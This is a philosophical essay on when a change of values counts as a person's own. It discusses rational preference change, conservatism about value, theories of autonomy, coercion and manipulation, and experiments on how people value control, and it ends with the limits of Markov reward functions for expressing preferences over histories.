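Even people who score the future by their current values can sometimes serve those values best by giving them up. Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, describes someone who has no marbles and wants as many as possible. A neighbour who has plenty and is tired of guarding them offers this person five, on the condition that they come to want exactly five. If they refuse, they get none. Their original preference ranks five marbles above none, so they should change what they want. Macintosh holds that a set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not be more likely to achieve the first set's aims.

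His more serious example is deterrence. A leader who wants to minimize harm faces an enemy who will attack unless the leader would really retaliate. Such a leader would not, since retaliation adds to the harm. The leader could prevent all of the harm by becoming someone who wants revenge.

Step 3 of the argument fails in these cases. Someone with different values will act differently, but other people respond to what a person wants as well as to what they do. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nothing the agent observes can depend on which utility function it has adopted. Macintosh's examples therefore don't refute their theorem, but they show that it doesn't apply to many ordinary dealings. In one of his examples, a lender would feel safer if the borrower were less fond of money.

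In a harder version, the neighbour will hand over five marbles only if the other person comes to hate marbles, and will then force them to keep all five. Macintosh thinks they should still change, because people have to choose by the preferences they have when they choose. One objection is that nothing can satisfy a preference that no longer exists. He replies that people buy life insurance for their families, even though they will be dead and want nothing when it pays out. This is a good reply to the objection, but the marble-hater, unlike the dead, would suffer from getting what they once wanted. Macintosh would count that suffering only if the person, when choosing, cares about what they will want later.

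Macintosh also mentions that these trades stop making sense if someone wants to keep a preference at least as strongly as they want anything else, because changing it no longer serves their preferences overall. He denies that rational people must have such a wish, but they are free to have it. This wish could explain why the giver still refuses the pill after setting up the trust.

### Keeping what already has value

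The giver might also think their concern for strangers is worth keeping simply because it exists and is good. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given and shouldn't shape everything to their aims.

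He is writing about things like statues and All Souls College in Oxford, so applying his principle to a person's own values extends it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, comes closer to making that extension. He counts practices and traditions among the things worth preserving, and in one example treats a painter's conception of herself as a painter as an existing thing of value. He also suggests that we may have some reason to accept our own values as given, although we can take this attitude too far.

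Suppose the giver's present outlook is worth 10 by some neutral measure, the alternative is worth 12, and whichever outlook the giver already has gets a bonus of 3. The giver should keep their outlook, by 13 to 12, but should switch if the alternative is worth 14. If somebody secretly replaces the giver's outlook with the alternative worth 12 overnight, the bonus moves to the new outlook, and the giver should not change back, by 15 to 10. No fixed ranking of the two outlooks gives both answers. Nebel describes how the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman model such cases with preferences that vary with a person's starting point. A reward function can do the same if each state records which outlook counts as the existing one, but somebody then has to decide how long a new outlook must last before it gets the bonus.

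Nebel (2021) turns this feature into an objection to Cohen in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. He imagines that All Souls College becomes, among other things, a Christian rock record label. If we could reverse the change immediately, Cohen would surely want to, yet his principle gives some reason to protect the new college and none to restore the old one. Nebel also questions whether caring about a thing means refusing a replacement. Someone who treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana might have no obvious reason for deep regret if they lost it while acquiring another of hers.

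Nebel considers two alternatives. The first, from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. This protects the giver's generosity only if the giver values it, and a generous person may think about the people they help and never about their own generosity. Nebel's own proposal is that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because this is good *for it*. Things can clearly be good for people, but it is much less clear that anything can be good for a set of values. If we apply the principle to the giver as a person, it allows the pill as long as a life of comfort would be better for them. It counts against the pill if the change would be drastic enough to replace them with someone else, because Nebel thinks the fact that a new person would be happy gives us no reason to create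 them. We therefore need a theory of personal identity to apply his principle to drastic cases.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a psychological explanation. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking those attachments hurts. Because attachment fades gradually after a loss, people want to restore what they had. Quigley thinks this disposition to keep things as they are is justified, within limits, because someone who is always looking for improvements may be less happy than someone content with what they have. This is a plausible account of why people hold on to a familiar outlook. It is a weaker reason to refuse a pill that would change someone's values, since a pill that also changed their attachments could spare them the pain and might leave them more content than before.

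### The reversal test

All these defences of the status quo may be rationalisations of a bias towards it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it would also oppose lowering it. According to Bostrom and Ord, these people should then explain why the present level is better than a little more or a little less. If they can't, we have reason to suspect an irrational bias. The rationale, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry *Reversal test*, is that when a quantity could take a wide range of values, it would be surprising if its actual value happened to be one of the few that a small change couldn't improve. There are good explanations, such as the burden of switching or uncertainty about the result, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give one.

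The people who were reluctant to take a drug that increases empathy would presumably also refuse one that reduces it. Nebel argues that Cohen's principle gives them part of an answer, because a change in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, though the benefits might still outweigh the damage. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, suspect that Cohen's principle is itself a form of status quo bias. Nebel agrees but doesn't see this as a criticism, since he thinks the bias is sometimes rational. He also argues that economists who derive all reasons from people's own preferences can't justifiably condemn it, because fully informed people may still have the bias, and calling it arbitrary assumes that facts about the objects of preferences support some preferences better than others.

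The test is weaker for values than for intelligence, because people judge a change to their values by the values they already have. Suppose someone gives away 10% of their income because they think that is the right share. They would refuse a pill that made them want to give 20%, and also one that made them want to give 5%. It is no coincidence that 10% comes out best, since they are judging by their present values. Someone who thinks 20% is right would find that 20% comes out best. The instrumental argument explains why people refuse a change in either direction, but it gives no evidence that their present values are good. The test has more force when a person also has another standard, such as a wish to be more generous than they are. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way to meet its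 burden of proof.

### Staying in the experience machine

The best-known experiments on this kind of bias use a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing the experiences are real. Someone who scored the future purely by later satisfaction would plug in for life. Nozick expects readers to refuse, and concludes that people care about what they do and who they are as well as how life feels to them.

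In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published results from a reversed version. He asked participants to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could either stay or go back to their real lives. Different groups read different descriptions of those lives.

| Life outside the machine | Would stay | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 46% | 54% |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
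| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already living in an experience machine and that their real life was in Monaco. If people mainly wanted contact with reality, most should have chosen to leave, but many chose to stay. He suggested that much of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine is a preference for the status quo. His results show that the starting point matters, but not that those who stayed were irrational. They would lose every friendship and project they remember if they left, and we would expect people to hold on to those on Quigley's account.

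Later studies changed other features of the story. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill that produces pleasant experiences than to enter a machine that does so, which suggests that some of the aversion is to the machine itself. In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the story by asking what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Respondents split almost evenly. This is poor support for the view that nearly everyone puts reality first, though people may choose differently for a stranger than for themselves.

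All these studies changed people's circumstances but not their values. A closer test would be to tell someone who loves comfort that a pill made them that way ten years ago, and offer them an antidote. The instrumental argument implies that they should refuse it, for the same reason the giver should have refused the pill. Some people would presumably take the antidote anyway, because they object to how they acquired their present values.

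## Autonomy, coercion and manipulation: when a change of values is one's own

People can object to how they acquired a value without objecting to the value itself. Philosophers discuss this objection as a matter of *autonomy*, which means governing one's life by one's own values, and they disagree about what makes a value one's own.

One case helps to compare their answers. In January, Ruth eats meat every day and sees nothing wrong with it. By December, she is convinced that killing animals for food is wrong. She could have reached this conviction in four ways:

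- *Argument.* A friend shows her how pigs live on large farms and answers her objections one at a time.
- *Threat.* Her employer will dismiss her if she eats meat at work or defends it. She complies, and after months of saying what the employer wants to hear, she finds that she believes it.
- *Covert conditioning.* Her husband alters the television so that every picture of meat comes with a flash of something revolting, too brief for her to notice. Meat starts to disgust her, and she concludes that eating it is wrong.
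- *Drug.* A pill makes her feel about pigs the way she feels about dogs, and the conviction follows within days.

Real methods are much less reliable. According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of subliminal messages and conditioning. Threats are also a poor way to change beliefs, because Ruth can't simply decide to believe something to keep her job. A threat changes what she does and says, and her beliefs change later, if at all.

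### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Rational persuasion* means trying to change someone's mind by giving them reasons one believes are good and letting them judge those reasons for themselves. Ruth's friend does this if she believes what she says and doesn't hide facts that count against her view. But someone can also steer a decision using only true statements. For example, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says 10% die.

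The most influential definition of *coercion* comes from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. As E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets it out, one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something only if:

1. P knowingly threatens to do something if Q does it;
2. the threat makes doing it a substantially worse option for Q than not doing it;
3. P makes the threat in order to stop Q, and intends Q to realise that it is a threat.

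Nozick also requires that Q hold back at least partly because of the threat. Ruth's employer meets all these conditions when she stops eating meat. The definition covers actions, so strictly speaking the employer coerces her into her diet but not into her conviction, which is a side effect.

Coercion differs from having fewer options. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, gives two examples. A person who doesn't know that the police will catch them is unfree to rob the bank, but has not been coerced. Someone who gives in to a bluff has been coerced, even though they were free to go ahead all along. Counting the options that Ruth has lost would therefore miss coercion by an employer who has no power to dismiss anyone but convinces her otherwise.

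Telling a threat from an offer also requires a *baseline*, meaning how things would have gone without the proposal. Anderson observes in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how the proposal changes the victim's situation. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every day says he won't do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task now. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he counts it as a threat. Anyone writing a penalty for coercion into a reward function must first choose a baseline, and that choice is partly moral.

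*Manipulation* is harder to define. People usually contrast it with both persuasion and coercion, but if it included everything in between, a great deal of harmless influence would count as manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several narrower definitions, and Ruth's case fits each differently.

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits the altered television, but it leaves out someone who makes Ruth feel guilty at every meal, since she can still think about whether to give in. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This also fits the television, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to overlook. Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure, which fits the nagging but not the television.

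According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery. On this account, the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the proper standards for beliefs, desires or emotions. If Ruth's husband is a sincere vegetarian, he thinks that her new belief is true and her new feelings are fitting. The account then oddly implies that he is tricking her only if he also accepts that people should base their beliefs on evidence.

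A broader definition, influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, covers both the television and the guilt trip, although "subverts" is rather vague. It also explains why changing someone's values with a drug is only sometimes manipulation. Someone who slips the pill into Ruth's tea manipulates her, but nobody does if she buys the same pill because she wishes she cared more about animals.

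### Whether people value control for its own sake

Ruth has a practical reason to dislike interference, since she usually knows better than others what is good for her. If this were her only reason, a reward function would need no separate term for interference, because its bad results would already lower the reward. Economists have tested whether people will pay for control when it brings them no practical benefit.

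*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) is an early attempt to measure how much people value making a decision themselves. Participants could keep the right to make a decision about a project or hand it to a partner, and they stated how much effort they would require from the partner in return. Each participant's answer identified two gambles, one with the decision right and one without, between which the participant was indifferent. The researchers later asked participants to put a cash value on the same gambles with no decision attached. Most people valued the gamble from handing over more highly, so they must have been demanding extra money to give up the right. Since the comparison holds the payoffs fixed, the result can't be explained by participants expecting to decide better than their partners. But the decision also affected the partner's earnings,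 so a liking for power over others could explain part of the result.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed this complication. Participants previewed questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated the chance that each of them would answer correctly. They then chose repeatedly whether a $20 prize would depend on their own answer or on the partner's. Someone who cared only about money and trusted their own estimates would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of these choices. Participants did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

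Risk can't explain this gap because the prize was always $20, and overconfidence can't explain it because the 56.4% already includes participants' inflated views of themselves. People may instead have a vaguer idea of a partner's ability than of their own, and dislike vague odds. Owens and colleagues tested this in a 2012 working paper by giving some participants much more information about the partner. The results were mixed. Across all choices, the excess of bets on oneself fell from 4.4 percentage points to 0.4, but the average premium calculated for each individual went up. People may also bet on themselves because they enjoy winning money with a right answer, which has little to do with autonomy.

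The cleanest test is by Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*. It first finds two lotteries that a participant considers equally good. One lottery stays fixed, and an earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2023), gives its prizes as 600 points with probability 0.25 and 1,600 with probability 0.75. The other pays either 600 points or a larger prize with equal probability, and the researchers adjust the larger prize over ten choices until the participant no longer minds which lottery they get. They then measure how much the participant would pay to pick between the two personally instead of letting another person pick. If *A* is the fixed lottery, *U*(*A*) its utility and *p* the price of choosing, the participant's utility is

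*U*(*A*) + *d* − *p* if they choose for themselves, and
*U*(*A*) if someone else chooses.

The other lottery has the same utility as *A*, so participants gain nothing by choosing well, and only *d* can justify paying. Across 1,422 participants, *d* averaged 5.0% of the expected value at stake. Of these participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. Some participants' choices were too inconsistent to show exactly which lotteries they found equally good. Among the 49% with highly consistent choices, *d* averaged 5.6%, and Freundt and colleagues calculate that any practical benefit of choosing that remained because of imprecise measurement was worth less than 1%.

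A reward function of the form R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) can include the term *d*, because *d* attaches to an action. But a single positive value of *d* would be wrong for more than a quarter of these participants. The value also depends on who or what would choose instead. When the alternative was a coin toss, the average premium fell by half, and 46.7% of participants would still pay.

This drop suggests that part of what people dislike is another person deciding for them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reached a different conclusion. Its experiments in France and Japan compared three possible motives (independence from others, power and self-reliance), and only self-reliance had a significant effect. If self-reliance were the whole explanation, losing a choice to a coin should be about as bad as losing it to a person. The two studies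 used different tasks, which may account for the disagreement. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, by Freundt and Herz, found that a preference for choosing was widespread in the nine countries studied but varied greatly between them. The preference was stronger in people who valued self-reliance and personal identity more.

All of these studies involve small sums and concern who makes a choice. None involves influence over what the chooser wants. Ruth's husband leaves every decision about dinner to her, so she loses none of the control that the experiments measure.

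### Autonomy as endorsement

On Kant's strict view, as Pettigrew describes it, autonomous preferences must come directly from the will and have no cause outside it. On that view, even the friend's argument would make Ruth less autonomous. Later philosophers allow outside causes as long as the person endorses the result on reflection.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version in 1971, arguing that a person acts freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. He illustrated this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, and when he gives in, he feels that a force other than himself has taken over. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires moves him. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account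 of autonomy in the 1970s, but added that a person's endorsement of their desires must have *procedural independence*, which means that it can't itself be a product of manipulation or deception.

Suppose the altered television gives Ruth only her disgust, and she wishes she could enjoy bacon again. She is like the unwilling addict, and Frankfurt's account correctly implies that the disgust isn't fully hers. But suppose the conditioning also makes her glad to feel disgusted. She endorses her new outlook as strongly as she would if her friend had persuaded her, and by Frankfurt's standard it is just as much her own. Frankfurt accepted this kind of consequence, arguing in 1975 that once a person identifies with what moves them, it doesn't matter what caused the desire or the identification.

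Few people who object to conditioning would withdraw the objection because the conditioning was thorough. Dworkin's extra condition gives the more plausible answer, that this Ruth is not autonomous, but it has a cost. To apply it, we need to know which influences count as manipulation, and we can't define manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy without going in a circle. His condition also depends on the past as well as on Ruth's present desires. (Whether endorsement by a meta-preference should carry special authority at all is a separate dispute.)

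### Autonomy as history

John Christman proposed in 1991 that autonomy depends on how a person acquired a desire. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and influences that impair it. The conditioned Ruth fails this test even if she now approves of everything about herself, because in January she would have resisted the conditioning had she paid attention to it.

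| How Ruth acquired her conviction | Is she glad to have it now? | Would she have resisted if she had understood what was happening? |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | Perhaps |
| Conditioning that also produced her approval | Yes | Yes |
| Pill in her tea | Yes | Yes |
| Pill she bought in order to change | Yes | No |

The "perhaps" in the first row is a serious problem. If Ruth was fond enough of meat in January, she might have walked out had she known the conversation would make her a vegetarian. Her conviction would then fail the test even though every step of her reasoning was sound. In later work, Christman asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the trait if they reflected on how they came to have it. Ruth wouldn't feel alienated from a conviction she owes to good arguments, so this version handles her case. But it has trouble with the parent whom a government covertly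 pressured into adopting, and who learns about the methods and is grateful for them.

Alfred Mele's example from 1995 compares two philosophers. Ann has made herself into a tireless worker over many years. Beth is equally talented but more relaxed about work, and their dean wants her to publish more. He hires brainwashers, who replace her values with Ann's overnight. Beth wakes up surprised by her enthusiasm, reflects on it and approves. Ann and Beth now have matching values and endorse them equally, yet Mele holds that only Ann's are her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and gave her values that she can't, in practice, get rid of. If he is right, a score based only on end states can't capture autonomy.

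Mele's account handles both the television and the pill in the tea, and it allows the pill that Ruth bought, because she arranged the bypassing herself. Childhood is the hard case, because nobody chooses their first values and a small child has little capacity for control to bypass. The account therefore permits ordinary upbringing, but it also seems to permit a sect to condition its children from birth and leave them unable to question its teachings.

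Something always shapes our values, but deliberate shaping can still be worse than the accidental kind. Some people defend *nudges*, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, by arguing that such influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, for example, would have had to put something there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of Jones, who is on a train so crowded that everybody bumps into everybody else. Jones uses the crush to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. The shove is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

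### Asking before and asking afterwards

A full theory of autonomy may be unnecessary in practice. Under a simpler rule, a change of values is acceptable if the person consented to it beforehand. This distinguishes the pill Ruth bought from the one in her tea, and it fits how people think about surgery or addiction treatment. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, so the rule also needs a definition of manipulation.

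The rule excludes too much. Ruth never agreed to let her friend change her mind, and hardly anyone agrees in advance to fall in love or be moved by a book. It is also unclear how well people can consent to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent, which change a person's core values. Paul argues that people can't know what such an experience will be like for them until they have had it. Someone who signs up for a life of comfort under the pill may understand the consent form without knowing what that life will be like for them.

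The opposite approach is to ask the person afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose that an influence is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's version, we explain to the person exactly how the nudge worked, and the nudge is acceptable if they are happy both with the decision and with having been influenced that way. Suppose a clinic puts the annual flu jab first in a list of options. Someone who was indifferent to the jab will probably not mind having been nudged towards it, and the test gives a sensible result.

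This test fails for the covertly nudged adopter, as Paul and Sunstein recognise in joint work that Pettigrew discusses. The parent sincerely approves of the government's methods, but that approval is partly a result of those methods. A flu jab, by contrast, changes nobody's values, so someone nudged into having one judges the nudge afterwards by the same standards as before.

Opposite policies can also both pass the test for the same person. If the government had covertly strengthened this person's attachment to the evening club, they might have been equally glad of that ten years later. Anyone who can influence people's values can therefore pass the test easily by choosing the influence that makes people most grateful.

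Requiring both prior consent and later approval would rule out the nudge towards adoption, but it would also rule out what Ruth's friend did, if Ruth would have refused to listen if asked first. The two requirements protect people from manipulation, but they can also block arguments that would correct people's mistakes.

### Responsiveness to reasons

Suppose Ruth learns that the farms in her friend's photographs closed thirty years ago and that pigs now live well. She will presumably reconsider her conviction if she gained it by argument, but if she gained it through conditioning, she may still feel the same disgust. This suggests that a new value is acceptable if the person would revise it when given good reason to. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based a theory of moral responsibility on a related idea. They argued that people are responsible for what they do if it comes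 from a process that responds to reasons and that they have come to treat as their own.

The simple version of the test fails if a subtler drug shifts Ruth's starting opinion about animals but leaves her reasoning intact. She would consider new evidence about pigs as carefully as anyone, so her conviction would respond to reasons even though she never had a reason for adopting it. The test also excludes some values that seem to be a person's own. A parent's love for their child may withstand any argument, and we usually still consider it the parent's own.

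We could test the process that produced the value rather than how the value behaves later. Ruth's friend could not have convinced her so easily that pigs enjoy slaughterhouses, because the evidence is against it, but the television could have made her disgusted by vegetables instead. An influence that would have worked equally well for any conclusion gives Ruth no assurance that this one is correct. This version of the test classifies all four routes correctly, including the subtler drug and the threat, since an employer who loved meat could have used the same methods. But it still counts against love, and against much of what parents teach small children, who would have absorbed different manners just as readily. It also requires someone to say which considerations are good reasons, and a committed meat-eater and a committed vegetarian may disagree.

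### Aspiration

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) deals with people who work towards values they do not yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, so her current values don't fully explain her effort. She isn't acting on her later values either, because she hasn't acquired them. Callard thinks the student acts on *proleptic* reasons, which combine something she already cares about, such as a good mark, with an imperfect sense that the music has more to offer. The change is her own because she causes it by trying to see the value more clearly.

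This fits a version of Ruth who suspects that she is missing something about animals and spends her weekends at a sanctuary to find out. It also describes many prospective parents better than a comparison between two fixed sets of preferences does. It doesn't cover changes that nobody sought. Ruth herself wasn't thinking of changing when her friend started talking, and a person who becomes a parent by accident may love the child without ever having aspired to. Manipulators can also exploit aspiration. A recruit might spend years struggling to share the values of a cult whose founder deceived them into wanting those values.

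### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form unconsciously to avoid the frustration of wanting what they can't have. Elster distinguishes this from *character planning*, in which a person deliberately learns to want what is available. He considers adaptive preferences non-autonomous and thinks it is a mistake to judge a society by how well it satisfies them. A woman whose family never let her go to school may say she has no interest in education, but this is only weak evidence that the arrangement suits her.

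Elster's account also explains what is wrong with Ruth's conviction if it began with the threat. Eating meat would have put her job at risk, and she came to think that meat wasn't worth having. If the employer withdrew the threat and her conviction vanished within a week, we would have good reason to suspect sour grapes.

Many cases of adaptation look healthy, however. A runner who loses the use of their legs may slowly stop caring about running and become absorbed in chess. They didn't plan this change, which happened because they could no longer run. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences if they would endorse them on reflection. This seems right about the runner, but the woman without schooling might endorse her preferences too. Serene Khader suggested in 2011 that the real objection to some adaptive preferences is that they are bad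 for the people who have them, and that these people are often autonomous. A woman who complies with an unfair custom may be making the best bargain she can and know exactly what she is giving up.

Ben Colburn defends a view closer to Elster's, arguing that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy when whatever explains them works only if it stays hidden from the person. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it only because they are out of reach. But the runner can say openly, "I play chess because I can't run any more", and enjoy it no less. This separates the two cases well, but the grateful adopter remains a problem, because the government's methods needed secrecy only at first and the parent's love continues after those methods are fully disclosed.

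### When to ask, and whom

Several of these tests depend on the person's approval, and Pettigrew points out that approval changes along with values. He asks when someone must endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous. If they only need to endorse it while they have it, an addict's craving will count as long as the addict approves of it whenever it is strong, which some philosophers want to deny. If they must also have endorsed it earlier, the new preferences of nearly everyone who goes through a transformative experience will fail the test. Even parents who freely chose to adopt will fail, because a child-free person does not yet endorse the preferences they would have as a parent.

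He also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of the *selves* that make up a life, where a new self begins whenever the person's values change. Philosophers distinguish *local* autonomy, which a person has at a particular time, from *global* autonomy, which concerns their life as a whole. We could say selves have the local kind and persons the global kind. But a self may last for decades, and we would still need to know which kind matters more when they conflict.

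They conflict when people restrict their own later choices. Pettigrew's example is someone at work who would like to spend five minutes on social media. They know that once they log on, they will want to stay for half an hour and will regret it afterwards. Suppose that at 1 p.m. they value five minutes at 10, staying off at 6 and half an hour at 2. An app that logs them off after five minutes costs the equivalent of 1.

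| Choice just before 1 p.m. | What happens | Score by preferences at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Install the app and log on | Five minutes | 9 |
| Log on without the app | Half an hour | 2 |
| Stay off | No social media | 6 |

Installing the app is the best choice as long as it costs less than 4. The app removes the option that the person would otherwise have taken at 1.05 p.m. Many philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that taking away someone's options reduces their autonomy. If autonomy belongs to each self, the person at 1 p.m. has reduced the autonomy of the person at 1.05. But if it belongs to the whole person, they have probably lost none, because they are directing their own life in a way that they will endorse for nearly all of it.

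People do restrict their later selves when given the chance. In an experiment in *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, participants chose work contracts that presented falling short as a loss, to make their later selves work harder. In a separate part of the research, having a choice improved people's performance beyond the benefit of getting tasks that suited them better. Binding oneself is also a choice, so it may bring some of this benefit even though it removes options.

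Social media is an easy case because the temptation lasts half an hour and the person's original preferences then return. Derek Parfit describes a harder one, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he does change his mind, he may hold his new values for the rest of his life. Considering his life as a whole then gives no clear answer, because he would endorse the document for one long part of it and resent it for another.

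## What a reward function can and cannot express

People who care how they acquired their values, as well as which values they end up with, are ranking histories. Whether a reward function can reproduce that ranking depends on which facts it takes as inputs.

### The same belief by two routes

Suppose Ruth, the meat-eater whose employer threatens to dismiss her, wants her beliefs to be true. She would rather be persuaded that eating meat is wrong than keep her present view. But she would rather keep her present view than come to believe the same thing because her employer wore her down.

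Let *u* be a function that scores only how things stand in December. Ruth either has the new conviction by then (call this state V) or still has the old one (M). Being persuaded and being threatened both lead to V, so her ranking requires

*u*(V) > *u*(M) > *u*(V),

which is impossible whatever numbers we choose.

Ruth objects to the threats themselves, whether or not she remembers them. If she does remember them, the two routes lead to different end states, and a function of end states could subtract points for the memory. But then her score would go up if she forgot, and there would be no penalty if her employer were subtle enough to leave no memory.

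A function of histories can score the two routes to V separately. If the threat and the change of mind happen in the same step, even a Markov reward is enough. It can give +4 for moving from M to V by argument, −4 for making the same move by threat, and 0 for staying in M, which preserves the order.

The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gave these two kinds of object their usual names. *Culmination outcomes* include only the final result, while *comprehensive outcomes* also include the process of choice and who did the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair but would not rush to take it, even though they would end up in the same chair either way.

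Such preferences can look inconsistent to someone who records only culmination outcomes. Imagine a guest who never takes the best chair that is free. Offered a good chair, a fair one and a poor one, the guest takes the fair one. If somebody else takes the good chair first, the guest takes the poor one. Economists normally expect a person's choice to stay the same when an option they didn't choose is removed. The guest breaks this rule if we describe the options only as chairs, but chooses consistently if we describe one of them as "taking the best chair available". Sen concludes that maximisation theory can accommodate concerns about process, although the regularities economists expect in people's choices need "significant modification". Martin Sandbu's article "Valuing Processes" (2007) similarly treats the way a result comes about as something people can value in its own right.

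### Staying with a first choice

No Markov reward can express some preferences over histories unless we change what the state records. Suppose someone will spend ten years as either a poet or a doctor, then a year at sea, then another ten years in either job. They don't mind which they choose first, but they want to return to the same one. When they come ashore, the state includes the date and the jobs available, but not what they did before.

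Let *p*₁ and *d*₁ be the rewards for spending the first decade as a poet or a doctor, and *p*₂ and *d*₂ the rewards for the second decade.

| Life | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Poet, then poet | *p*₁ + *p*₂ |
| Doctor, then doctor | *d*₁ + *d*₂ |
| Poet, then doctor | *p*₁ + *d*₂ |
| Doctor, then poet | *d*₁ + *p*₂ |

The rewards in the two steady lives add up to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *d*₁ + *d*₂, and so do the rewards in the two lives with a switch. If both steady lives were better than both lives with a switch, the steady lives would have to add up to more, so no choice of numbers can express the wish. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks *p*₂ and *d*₂ by the same factor.

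The problem disappears if the state on coming ashore includes the first vocation. A reward of 1 for a second decade that matches the first, and 0 otherwise, gives each steady life 1 and each switch 0. (Without the year at sea, the state would already include the person's current job, and a penalty for changing jobs would be enough.)

Ruth's case usually has the same structure, because influence and its effects rarely happen in the same step. Suppose somebody argues with her or threatens her in March, and she either changes her mind in June or doesn't. She might score the four possibilities like this:

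| | Changes her mind in June | Keeps her view |
|---|---|---|
| Argument in March | 10 | 6 |
| Threat in March | 2 | 5 |

Changing her mind adds 4 points after an argument and subtracts 3 after a threat. If the state in June contains no record of March, a Markov reward has to add or subtract the same amount for a change of mind in both rows. Penalising the threat in March lowers both scores in the second row equally, so a reward that favours a change of mind after an argument would still favour one after a threat.

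### Three ways to define a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that this kind of failure is not peculiar to one way of stating what somebody wants. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Alice can define her task as

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than every other policy;
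- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, which may also have gaps.

For each kind of task, there is at least one combination of task and environment for which no Markov reward works. The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, where Alice wants Bob to take each action in exactly one state. If we swap the names of the actions in one of the states, it becomes the vocation case. The paper also shows that Alice can't make a Markov reward work for this task by choosing a different discount factor or by changing which states follow from which actions.

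In one example, Alice wants Bob to keep moving in the same direction on a grid. She will accept any direction, but not a mixture. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why a Markovian reward function cannot express this preference. If going north and going east are both optimal at every square, a policy that goes north from one square and east from the next must be optimal too. Someone who would be content with any of several ways of life, provided they stuck to it, has the same kind of preference as Alice.

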